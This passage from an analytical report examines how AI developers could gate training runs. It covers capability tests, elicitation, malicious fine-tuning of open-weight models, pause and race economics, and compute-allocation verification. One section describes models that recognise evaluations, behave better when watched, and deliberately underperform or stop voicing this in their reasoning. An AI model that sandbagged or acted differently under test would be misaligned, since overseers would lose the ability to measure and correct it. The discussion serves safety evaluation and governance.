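*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) similarly proposes using two kinds of test to measure how much a model helps people do harm. Trials with human participants can take months, so researchers would predict a new model's trial results from its scores on quicker benchmarks. They would run the trials only as spot checks and for models whose predicted results cross a threshold.

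Developers could move more capabilities into the first two rows by recording forecasts before each run and publishing them afterwards with the results. If the true score fell within the predicted range for 29 independent forecasts in a row, this would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of such forecasts fail. The forecasts would have to be about dangerous abilities in frontier models, including those that RL improves as a by-product, because success in forecasting mathematics scores doesn't carry over to them.

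Tests at closely spaced checkpoints would help settle how abruptly these abilities appear. If a model's score on complete hacking tasks rose from 1% to 36% over a tenfold increase in compute, testing after each fourfold increase could give useful warning. If the rise took less than a doubling, as it did for induction, those tests would be too far apart. Developers already save the checkpoints, so they could run these tests on past models without new training.

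## Whether tests reveal what a model can do

A model passes a gate by doing badly at dangerous tasks, so anything that lowers its score makes it look safer. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers put too little work into elicitation (getting the model to perform at its best). A model that lacks the ability when tested may gain it later through further training or better tools. Some models detect that they are being tested and may deliberately underperform. Tests also don't cover dangers that the testers have not thought of.

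### What later training and tools add

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed ways to improve a finished model and converted each into extra training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute C performs as well with an improvement as an ordinary model trained with compute C′. The compute-equivalent gain is then

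C′/C

One example is Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much compute as the model's original training. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. On many tests, asking a model to reason step by step helped more than a ninefold increase in training compute would have. This required no further training, but each answer took about ten times as much computation. Most of the improvements were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute. Some were equivalent to more than a twentyfold increase, which would have exceeded Anthropic's original sixfold margin.

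These figures are rough and describe old models. Davidson and colleagues took them from other researchers' papers, which mostly describe techniques that worked, and have little confidence in any single estimate. A gain on one test may not carry over to others. Developers now also teach models to reason and use tools during RL, so adding these abilities to a finished model probably helps less than it did in 2023.

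A checkpoint from before RL does not yet have the gains from RL. The gap between GPT-4o and o3, and the yearly gains that Ivanov measured at a fixed pretraining loss, both suggest that a test at the end of pretraining can miss a large part of what the finished model will be able to do, though neither comparison isolates the effect of RL.

The software around a model matters too. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the practical improvement in AI between April and December 2025 came from harnesses, the programs that give a model tools and manage its work. It reports this as the experience of software engineers and does not measure it. A developer can allow for the possibility by testing each checkpoint with the best harness it has and retesting when a better one appears, even if the weights have not changed.

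### Training a copy to be dangerous

A more direct approach is to try to make a copy of the model as dangerous as possible. OpenAI did this in 2025 before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, which anyone could then retrain. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call the method malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and a seven-figure computing budget but could not have trained such a model from scratch.

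The researchers used RL to reward a copy of gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none. They also trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology, where the model practised on specialist questions while using a web browser, and in hacking, where it practised on 264 challenges from security contests. They mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High level in both subjects. In biology, they also compared it with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

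Retraining changed the biology results a great deal. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained copy beat the expert score of about 20%. The retrained copy still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, but on most tests at least one other already scored about as well as gpt-oss had before the retraining.

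Hacking ability barely improved. The gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and no model completed a simulated network attack without hints. Other elicitation methods added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. A well-funded attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay hidden on a live network probably couldn't.

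OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss partly because of these results. They estimate the worst case, but a real attacker might do better because the training sets were small and the harnesses simple. The researchers did not retrain the rival models, so they probably overstated how much danger gpt-oss added to what was already available.

For a gate during training, the zero on the biology questions is the most useful finding. A refusal is not evidence of inability, so the developer should test a version that does not refuse. The small gain in hacking is less reassuring, because Wallace and colleagues attribute its size partly to the extensive training gpt-oss had already received to work as an agent. A checkpoint from the end of pretraining would lack that training and might gain more.

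Retraining a copy also creates the capability the gate is meant to catch. OpenAI's July incident began in a test of hacking ability, so the developer should contain the test at least as strictly as the run. It should keep the copy on an isolated network and delete it after the test.

### Models that recognise a test

Developers and outside testers reported in 2025 and 2026 that frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Some models' written reasoning has mentioned this, and some models have behaved better as a result. There is less evidence that models deliberately score badly. Researchers have seen this mainly in experiments that gave a model a reason to do so, for example by telling it that a high score would lead to restrictions. These experiments show that models can underperform on purpose, but not how often they do so in ordinary tests.

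Whether a model recognises a test matters especially when the test measures how the model is inclined to behave. A model that ignores bait because it recognises it as bait may still attack a real system, so Astra's clean record is reassuring only if the bait was convincing.

Deliberate underperformance would also undermine tests of capability. If half of dangerous models hid the ability, a test would catch only half as many of them, as in the earlier case where half developed the ability after the gate. Repeating the test would hardly help, because the same models would hide the ability each time. The developer can look for an unexplained gap between scores on dangerous tasks and harmless tasks of similar difficulty. Retraining a copy of the model also helps, but only if the copy sometimes succeeds, because the training works by rewarding success.

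Testers have relied heavily on written reasoning to notice these problems, so Pachocki's reasons for trusting that reasoning less apply here too. If testers report fewer cases of underperformance in future models, the models may have stopped underperforming or just stopped writing about it.

### METR's update of November 2026

A model's abilities can be hard to measure even when it performs as well as it can. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and getting harder to measure.

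METR's established measure is the time horizon. To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and records how long they take. Its staff first choose a harness for the model on a small, separate set of tasks. The model then attempts each of the main tasks six times, and people check suspicious runs for cheating, which would make a model look more capable than it is. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

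P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a human expert needs, h is the time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the model succeeds half the time.

To find h, the researchers need tasks that the model often fails. If it completes nearly all of them, they can tell that h is long but not how long. For the 12-hour horizon that surprised Cotra in February, Planned Obsolescence gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, going from 5.3 to 66 hours takes 13 months.

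The November update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models did less well on the judgement tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results clearly useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

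Suppose a developer has a gate for models that can automate AI research. The latest models look close to the threshold on long software tasks but well short of it on judgement tasks. The developer should decide before the run which kind of task the gate depends on, since it could otherwise pick the more convenient result afterwards. Software tasks are easier to score automatically, but this also makes them easier to train on with RL, so performance on them may rise well before judgement does.

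The exact horizons are also less certain than the trend. METR's standard analysis takes the average time of successful human attempts as a task's true length. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in those times and for people who tried and failed, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be 17 hours or 92. At the current rate, horizons grow by that factor in a little over four months.

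A margin expressed as a multiple of task length is also unreliable because the same multiple can be much easier to cover at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are barely more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer that stops a model at one-tenth of a dangerous horizon would get much less warning if that horizon is 30 minutes than if it is five hours.

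The average also does not show which tasks a model completes reliably. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR found that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A model might complete a dangerous task of that length every time, so a gate that relies on the horizon also needs tests of the dangerous task itself.

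Harder tests are possible but slow to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two experts attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. That is a small expense compared with a run costing hundreds of millions, so time is the bigger problem. METR's evaluations usually take one to two weeks even when the tasks already exist. If tests were scheduled every ten days, one thorough evaluation would often still be running when the next was due. The developer should prepare the hard tasks before the run, use quick tests at most test points, and save the thorough evaluation for a gate where training stops until the results are in.

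### Dangers that nobody listed

All these tests concern dangers that somebody has already identified. Pich, Loch and De Meyer (2002), in *On Uncertainty, Ambiguity, and Complexity in Project Management*, studied projects whose managers cannot list every outcome that matters. In one of their examples, the managers of a company preparing land for houses in southern California knew that the soil might be wet and could plan for that. They could not plan in the same way for finding prehistoric ruins or a rare species, which would completely change the work.

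Pich and colleagues give an exact condition for when planning is enough. A team sorts the possible states of the world into events that it can tell apart. Its list of events is adequate if, for any two states ω₁ and ω₂ in the same event and any course of action A,

Π(ω₁, A) = Π(ω₂, A)

where Π is the project's payoff. In a training run, two models with identical test results belong to the same event. The tests are adequate only if continuing would turn out equally well for both. If one of them also has a dangerous ability that no test covers, the developer will treat the two alike and be wrong about one.

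Calculations like those in the three-stage example do not help here, because they need a probability for each outcome. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about AI disasters and suggests a way to leave fewer of them unimagined. One group would write detailed scenarios, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate their likelihood and cost. The US government already asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks. An AI developer could commission scenarios before each run and turn the plausible ones into tests. The paper supports its proposal with a mathematical model rather than a trial, and some dangers would remain unimagined.

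Pich and colleagues offer two remedies for what remains. One is learning, in which the team watches for results that do not fit its picture of the project and then changes the plan, rather than following a contingency plan written in advance. Learning requires spare time, people with the authority to replan, and incentives that do not punish staff for surprises they could not control.

For a training run, learning would mean planning only the next segment in detail and reading samples of the model's behaviour as well as its scores. Any result well outside the forecast would be a reason to pause the run and investigate, even if it didn't look dangerous. OpenAI did something like this when it turned its long-running model's misbehaviour into new tests. This approach works only if the team survives the surprise, so in RL with tools it depends on containment.

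The other remedy is selectionism, which means pursuing several approaches at once and keeping whichever turns out best. NASA did this with the lunar module in the 1960s, and carmakers build several complete prototypes before choosing one. With m attempts, the payoff is

max(Π₁, Π₂, …, Πₘ)

less the cost of the attempts. A developer could train several models with different data or methods and continue only with the one that seemed safest.

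The formula assumes that a failed attempt costs only its budget, but a dangerous model can do harm during training even if the developer later rejects it. If each of four models independently has a 20% chance of being dangerous, there is a 59% chance that at least one is. The developer must also choose among them using the same incomplete tests. *Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty* compares the remedies in a model of a complex project and favours learning when the team cannot try its candidates in a realistic environment. For a frontier model, that environment is public use, where the developer least wants to discover an unknown danger.

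Parallel attempts make more sense for small models and for testing. If each of three independent teams has a 60% chance of finding a dangerous ability, at least one will find it 94% of the time. The teams would have to use different methods and avoid sharing their early ideas, because a blind spot they all had would remove most of the benefit.

Pich and colleagues suggest learning when separate attempts are expensive and the result is not urgent, and parallel attempts when learning is difficult and time is short. Full-sized runs are very expensive, which favours learning, although a developer racing its rivals will want results urgently. They also mention changing the project if the organisation cannot manage its uncertainty. For a training run, that could mean a smaller model or RL without access to outside networks. Their paper is theoretical, and they say its ideas still need testing in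 practice.

### When a test cannot rule a capability out

Passing a test is stronger evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability when the test has a higher detection rate. A developer could estimate that rate by giving the testers 20 models known to have dangerous abilities, including some trained to conceal them. If the testers found the ability in 14, the estimated detection rate would be 70%, but with only 20 models the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%.

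With that range of detection rates, a model that passes the test in the three-stage example has a 3% to 13% chance of being dangerous. That whole range is below the break-even limit for the original loss, so the developer could continue without knowing the exact detection rate. For a loss a hundred times larger, the whole range is far above the limit, and the developer should treat a pass as inconclusive. The true chance of danger may also be higher, since abilities that researchers plant in a model could be easier to find than ones that arise in training.

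When it is unclear whether a model has a capability, reviewers at a gate can assume it does and check whether the safeguards would be adequate. OpenAI took roughly this approach with Astra in August. The table applies this rule to particular results.

| Test result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The model shows the dangerous ability | Hold until safeguards for that ability are in place |
| A retrained copy with good tools stays well below the threshold | Go, until the next test point |
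| The model fails, but testers used weak elicitation or it may have held back | Hold for a better test, or apply the safeguards |
| The model succeeds at nearly every task in the test | Apply the safeguards, since its upper limit is unknown |
| The result is far from the forecast in either direction | Hold and investigate |

Pausing a run to wait for a better test makes sense only if the developer can have one ready soon. If the hard tasks would take six months to build, the practical choice is between safeguards and a less ambitious run. Assuming the worst also places an unnecessary burden on developers whose models turn out to be harmless, as many will. If monitoring is an adequate safeguard, that burden is modest compared with stopping a run. It is much larger when no adequate safeguard exists, because the developer must keep the run on hold or abandon it without having shown that the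 model was dangerous.

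## Whether waiting pays when learning needs progress and rivals continue

A developer that delays a run to get a better test or safeguard gains only if someone learns something useful in the meantime and the opportunity remains afterwards. Economists disagree about the first condition, and the second depends on what rivals do.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman made the economic case for going slowly in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). They modelled a technology that raises productivity in many industries but may prove disastrous. Society learns about the danger as time passes, so it should adopt the technology gradually, speeding up as disaster looks less likely. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason for slower adoption.

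Joshua Gans replied in 2025 that whether waiting pays depends on how people learn about a technology's harms. If they discover harms only by using the technology, slow adoption also delays discovery. That favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it.

If a fault shows up once in 10,000 uses, people will use the system about 10,000 times before they find it, whether that takes one week or ten. Slow adoption therefore reduces only the harm done between discovery and repair. During a two-week repair, a system used 10,000 times a week will run another 20,000 times, while one used 1,000 times a week will run another 2,000 times. Gans's argument is therefore strongest for small harms that are quick to fix, and it fails if a single use could do irreparable damage.

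Uncertainty about an untrained model is largely what Pindyck called technical uncertainty, so Gans's argument seems to apply to training runs. But a developer can also learn from models it already has, and from smaller runs like those OpenAI used while its largest was on hold. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the day could not deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught developers little about alignment. He says developers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the progress that learning required has already happened, and a hold can now be productive.

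### When to pause for safety research

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, turns this into a model. A laboratory divides its growing compute between customers, research on capabilities and research on safety. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, at the rate

dS/dt = a × g(F) × y(s)

where F is the capability of the best model, g(F) describes how research opportunities change with capability, s is the share of compute spent on safety, and y(s) is the effect of that share. The productivity of safety research, a, is unknown. Returns to compute diminish. In Gan's main scenario, raising the safety share from 5% to 100% makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

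The hazard, which is the rate at which catastrophe arrives, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the danger of operating a model of capability F, and it accumulates every month. The term with k(F) is the danger of moving to a stronger model, and it depends on how far capability rises. Adding 0.69 to S halves both terms.

A pause stops the second danger but not the first. If the laboratory afterwards follows its original path, a short pause reduces the total hazard, per month of pause, by

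v = mA − w

where m is the knowledge gained per month, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still. Gan takes the scenario's main figures from the AI Futures Project. Going from fully automated software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of losing control. At the start, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so a month's pause saves 0.117. The saving shrinks over time and turns negative at about month 16. By then the current model is dangerous to operate, and little of the path remains for new knowledge to protect. (A developer could lower w by switching the model off, but it would lose the chance to study it.)

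This favours pausing early. A later pause can still be better if stronger models make safety research more productive, or if lessons from weak models stop applying to strong ones. Compare a pause at date t₁ with one of the same length at a later date t₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the extra knowledge from each that is still useful at a given moment, and E₁ and E₂ the hazard during each pause. The later pause is safer if

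∫ from t₂ to the end of λ(e^(−z₁) − e^(−z₂)) > ∫ from t₁ to t₂ of λ(1 − e^(−z₁)) + E₂ − E₁

The left side is the extra protection that the later pause gives after t₂. The right side is the protection lost before t₂, plus any extra danger during the pause.

For example, suppose the total hazard is 0.3 in the first half of the path and 1.1 in the second. A pause at the start produces enough knowledge to halve the hazard, but half of that knowledge is useless by the midpoint, so it cuts the second-half hazard by only 29%. A pause at the midpoint halves the second-half hazard. The hazard during the pause is 0.02 at the start and 0.05 at the midpoint. Compared with pausing at the start, pausing at the midpoint removes 0.23 more hazard from the second half, but it adds 0.15 in the first half and 0.03 during the pause, or 0.18 in total. The later pause is therefore better, with a 59% chance of catastrophe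 against 61%. If the early knowledge had kept its full value, pausing at the start would have lowered the chance to 51%.

Gan's results for a 12-month pause follow the same pattern.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Knowledge kept over the whole path | Best month to start | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% |
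| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 27% |

Waiting makes a noticeable difference only in the last case, where pausing immediately would leave a 30% chance. A developer that wants to postpone its pause because it will learn more from better models should therefore also show that what it could learn now will soon be out of date.

Regulators may want to promise both a ceiling on the monthly hazard and a limit on delay. In the scenario, the ceiling is about 0.05 a month and no milestone may arrive more than 12 months late. Without safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would exceed the ceiling 57-fold. Learning enough to meet the ceiling would take 17.2 months with all compute spent on safety at the assumed productivity, and 30 months are available. If productivity is below 57% of the assumed value, the learning would take longer than 30 months and no policy could keep both promises.

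One policy keeps them at any productivity above 69%. The laboratory does only safety research for a year, then follows its original path a year late. By then its compute has quadrupled, so development needs an eighth of the total instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, but customers receive nothing for 30 months, which few companies could survive. If regulators could rule out productivity below the assumed value, a learning phase of 7.5 months would be enough, and customers would lose 4.1% of five years' services instead of 13%.

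These results all depend on how effective safety research is, which nobody has measured. If it achieves nothing, holding capabilities research to 7.7% of compute raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world spends longer with each dangerous model. The scenario's 75% is also a judgement, and surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give medians of 5–10%. Gan represents the rival only by the 12-month limit on delay, so the model does not show how a rival would respond.

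### How competition erodes the option to wait

In Pindyck's widget example, building the factory at once was worth $300 and waiting a year was worth $386. If a rival has probability p of taking the whole market during that year, waiting is worth $386 × (1 − p), which is more than $300 only if p is below 22%. When each rival independently has a 10% chance of moving first, the firm should wait if it has two rivals but not if it has three.

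Steven Grenadier's *Option Exercise Games* (2002) analyses this erosion for any number of firms. As the number of competitors grows, the option to wait quickly loses its value, and firms invest when a project is worth barely more than it costs. A firm with no competitors, facing the same uncertainty, might wait until the project was worth twice its cost.

Competition can lead rivals to wait rather than rush. Helen Weeds (2002) studied two firms competing for a single patent, each unsure when its research would succeed. If one firm starts, the other may have to follow, so both may hold back for fear of setting off a race. Tan cites Weeds's comparison with marathon runners, who keep pace with one another and put off the sprint.

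### A race that both sides lose

Tan's own model explains why AI developers might sprint anyway. Two identical players are each able to deploy artificial general intelligence, and the game ends when one of them does. Deployment costs the leader I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise each player loses D. Their expected payoffs are

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

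Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. A player that compares leading with following can ignore it, and prefers to lead once V exceeds

I / [(1 − 2S)π]

But leading has a positive expected payoff only if V exceeds

[I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]

Tan calls the values between these thresholds the "suicide region". There, the players rush to deploy even though each expects to lose by doing so. For the region to exist, (1 − π)D must be greater than SI/(1 − 2S). Tan prints a different condition, but this one follows from the two thresholds. If the winner takes everything, S is zero and any possible catastrophe creates the region.

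With V = 100, I = 10, π = 0.8, D = 400 and S = 0, the thresholds are 12.5 and 112.5, so the players are in the region. The leader's expected payoff is −10 and the follower's is −80. If D were ten times as large, the payoffs would be −730 and −800. Leading is better than following by 70 in both cases, which is why Tan concludes that a worse catastrophe does not deter anyone.

That conclusion depends on each player being certain that the other will deploy. If neither deploys, both get zero. The table shows one player's expected payoff, assuming each is equally likely to be first when both rush.

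| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Player waits | 0 | −80 |
| Player rushes | −10 | −45 |

The best choice is to do whatever the rival does. A player should wait if it thinks the rival is less than 22% likely to rush. If the size of the catastrophe, D, were ten times as large, the player should wait even if that likelihood were as high as 95%, because rushing would eliminate the small chance that nobody deploys. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters when there is any real doubt about the rival. A RAND study that Tan cites similarly found that restraint can be stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan responds that RAND modelled the choice before a race begins, whereas here the race is already under way. We would need evidence beyond the algebra to know whether developers can still believe in one another's restraint.

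Two other assumptions also favour rushing. The follower gets nothing, although rivals in today's AI market all have paying customers. The game also has a single irreversible deployment, so no player can release a system gradually or withdraw it. A third assumption, that both players are equally safe, may understate the problem. If a player believes that its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, the advantage of leading rises from 70 to 110, and it grows with D. If each player thinks it is the more careful one, both would race harder.

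Tan predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race unless it changed the payoffs. The events of 2026 are some evidence against this. OpenAI paused its training after the Hugging Face incident, and Amodei gives the incident as one of two reasons for slowing down, the other being AI's growing role in building its successors. But the companies paused training only briefly and kept selling their existing models, which is much easier than giving up a decisive lead.

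One of Tan's two proposed changes to the payoffs is to make the leader post money that it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. Tan calculates that the liability should be 2D, because each player loses D in a catastrophe, but admits that nobody could post that much. A much smaller amount could still change the decision. In the example, a forfeit of 70 would cancel the advantage of leading if the leader were certain to lose it. If the leader lost the money only when its system proved unsafe, which happens one time in five, the amount would have to be 350.

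The other change is to share the prize. In the example, the follower would have to get about 44% of it before the leader's advantage disappeared. A company can promise to share profits, but a government that expected AI to bring military dominance could hardly make a credible promise to share that dominance.

### Slowing down together

If each developer is willing to hold back as long as the others do, they need an agreement and a way to check that everyone is keeping it. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "pace the frontier". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a given capability arrive.

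Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic has begun the first step alone. Amodei acknowledges that the second is legally difficult without government support. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

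Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and objects to letting the industry police itself. An agreement that slowed everyone equally would preserve Anthropic's lead. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice, but prefers it to a pause because a country that pauses may have to resume from a worse position.

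Foreign rivals may be less of an obstacle to waiting than they seem, because their speed depends partly on the leader's. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project puts the leading country four to eight months ahead and thinks its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader's progress stopped. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks would use up between a sixth and a third of a lead of that size. A company whose closest competitor is domestic may have a much smaller lead.

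### Checking what rivals are doing

Companies have started to publish some of the information an agreement would need. Kaplan released Anthropic's pretraining losses in response to OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

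Such disclosures can also help competitors. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that the evidence could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, which would not reassure a rival that had hoped Anthropic would slow down.

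Larsen and Dean (2026) propose the most detailed verification plan in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would regularly disclose what they use their chips for, then move most of the compute used for capabilities research to customers and safety. In their example, capabilities research falls from 64% of compute to 19%. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, which they think is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to negotiate a more durable agreement.

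A rough calculation suggests why a fixed share of compute gives only a limited delay. If a company's compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, 15% of it will equal 64% of today's total after about 12½ months.

Dean and Larsen (2026) explain on their website of the same name how the disclosures would work. The company would record each job's chip-hours, its owner and, for research, the code and data. A mixture of AI and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into capabilities and other work. The company might publish the totals every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 projects labelled harmless, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. An outside auditor would check the result. If 10% of the compute labelled harmless were capabilities work, a sample of 30 would include some of it 96% of the time. If the share were 2%, the sample would miss it more often than not.

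Dean and Larsen say this basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat. They think further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company under a 15% cap could really be using 21%, or 40% more than its allowance.

Some of the error comes from the categories themselves, because a method for making models follow instructions may improve both safety and capability. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that the boundary is fuzzy and would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than count capabilities research as harmless. That makes cheating harder, but it may also discourage the safety research that gives the delay its value. A company could also cheat by doing the forbidden work on chips that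 nobody monitors. For this reason, Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit on AI research, even a delay in using new models internally, requires companies to disclose how they use their compute and to have those disclosures verified.

### Building the power to act later

Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on being able to regulate well later. They assume that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, that it will need some government oversight, and that building the necessary institutions takes years.

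The measures include confidential reports to government, audits, whistleblower protection and public testing of models. Winter and Bullock argue that these cost companies very little. An abandoned American rule would have required about five companies to email the government every few months. Winter and Bullock also recommend if-then rules, which take effect only when a stated trigger occurs, and definitions that a regulator can update. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, but within months of the bill's veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading reasoning model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

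In real-options terms, the government gains the right to intervene without committing itself to do so. Like a developer's right to abandon a run, this right has little value unless its holder uses it in time. An if-then rule triggered by a serious incident cannot prevent the first such incident. Winter and Bullock reject licensing that approves only systems already proven safe, partly because authoritarian states would continue regardless. Their approach is therefore best suited to dangers preceded by some warning. Even so, a government that later wanted to enforce a shared limit would need the same inspectors and reporting powers, so people who favour stricter rules have good reason to support putting these in place now.

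### When one developer should pause alone

Until there is an agreement, a developer has to decide whether its own pause would do any good. Suppose a hold costs 10, including lost competitive position, and what the developer learns lowers the chance that its model is dangerous from 20% to 15%. If a dangerous model causes a loss of 400, the hold prevents an expected loss of 20. But if there is a probability r that a rival would cause the same loss anyway, the benefit is only

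20 × (1 − r)

The hold is worthwhile if r is below 50%.

The value of r depends on the kind of harm. If a model breaks into a hospital's computers during training, a rival's model may break into another hospital, but that does not make the first break-in less harmful. For such accidents r is close to zero, so a developer should delay a run it cannot contain, even if its competitors continue. Tan's model describes the other extreme, a single catastrophe that would ruin everyone regardless of who caused it. In that case, pausing alone helps only if the rival might also stop, would not catch up before the pause ends, or is likely to be safer.

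The developer also needs something specific to learn. A pause to finish a monitor, repair an isolated network or study an existing model can produce results in weeks, but it won't show what an untrained model will be able to do. Developers should usually pause before the model becomes more dangerous to operate, because late pauses did more harm than good in Gan's calculation.

A pause is worth more if rivals can see it and know what would end it. In the example, a 30% chance that a rival responds with an equally useful pause raises the expected benefit by up to 6. To get that benefit, the developer would have to announce the pause, let outsiders confirm it, and publish the conditions for resuming, so that rivals can tell it from a technical delay and do not expect it to end without warning.

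## Whether organisations stop when a gate says stop

In the three-stage example, the developer abandoned every model that its test flagged. Suppose it does so only with probability u, and otherwise finishes the model. With the imperfect test, the run is then worth

53.2u − 20

The run's value falls from 33.2 if the developer always obeys the test to −20 if it never does. The run breaks even when u, the probability that the developer obeys, is about 38%. In one careful experiment, only 48% of participants dropped a product they had good reason to drop. At that rate, the run would be worth about 5.5, and the developer would lose more than half of the value the gate added.

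### Failing products and favourable beliefs

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, asked senior executives what to do with a new product that had done badly since launch. Between 45% and 100% of them kept it going, depending on the version of the experiment. When the researchers gave the financial information for that decision to 20 academic experts, all 20 chose to stop.

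The researchers tried five ways of helping executives stop. Better information made little difference. Having executives write their own stopping rule at the launch didn't help much either, and some later ignored the rule. The two most effective measures were committing executives in advance to a rule they had not written and having a new person make the second decision. Bringing in a new person worked slightly better, but neither measure eliminated the bias.

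This is a warning about criteria that an AI developer writes for itself. The comparison is imperfect, because a company that publishes its rules faces some consequences for breaking them, while an executive in an experiment faces none. But a company can rewrite a published rule, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. Anthropic did so openly and gave its reasons, which is better than ignoring the rule, but a gate still offers little protection if the developer can move it when close to reaching it.

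Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*, investigated why people persist. They had 142 business students and mid-level managers read about a company deciding whether to spend $2.5 million on machinery to make an improved truck valve. An analyst's report was favourable. Some participants made the launch decision themselves and were told that success would put them on the fast track to senior management. In the scenario given to others, they only gave an anonymous opinion to the boss who made the decision, then spent two years on a different project.

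All the participants then learned that an uncorrectable production fault had left the valve with a much smaller market share than expected. Selling the machinery would bring in more than the product was likely to earn. Of the 130 participants who had favoured the launch, or whose forecasts implied that they would have, 68 kept the product.

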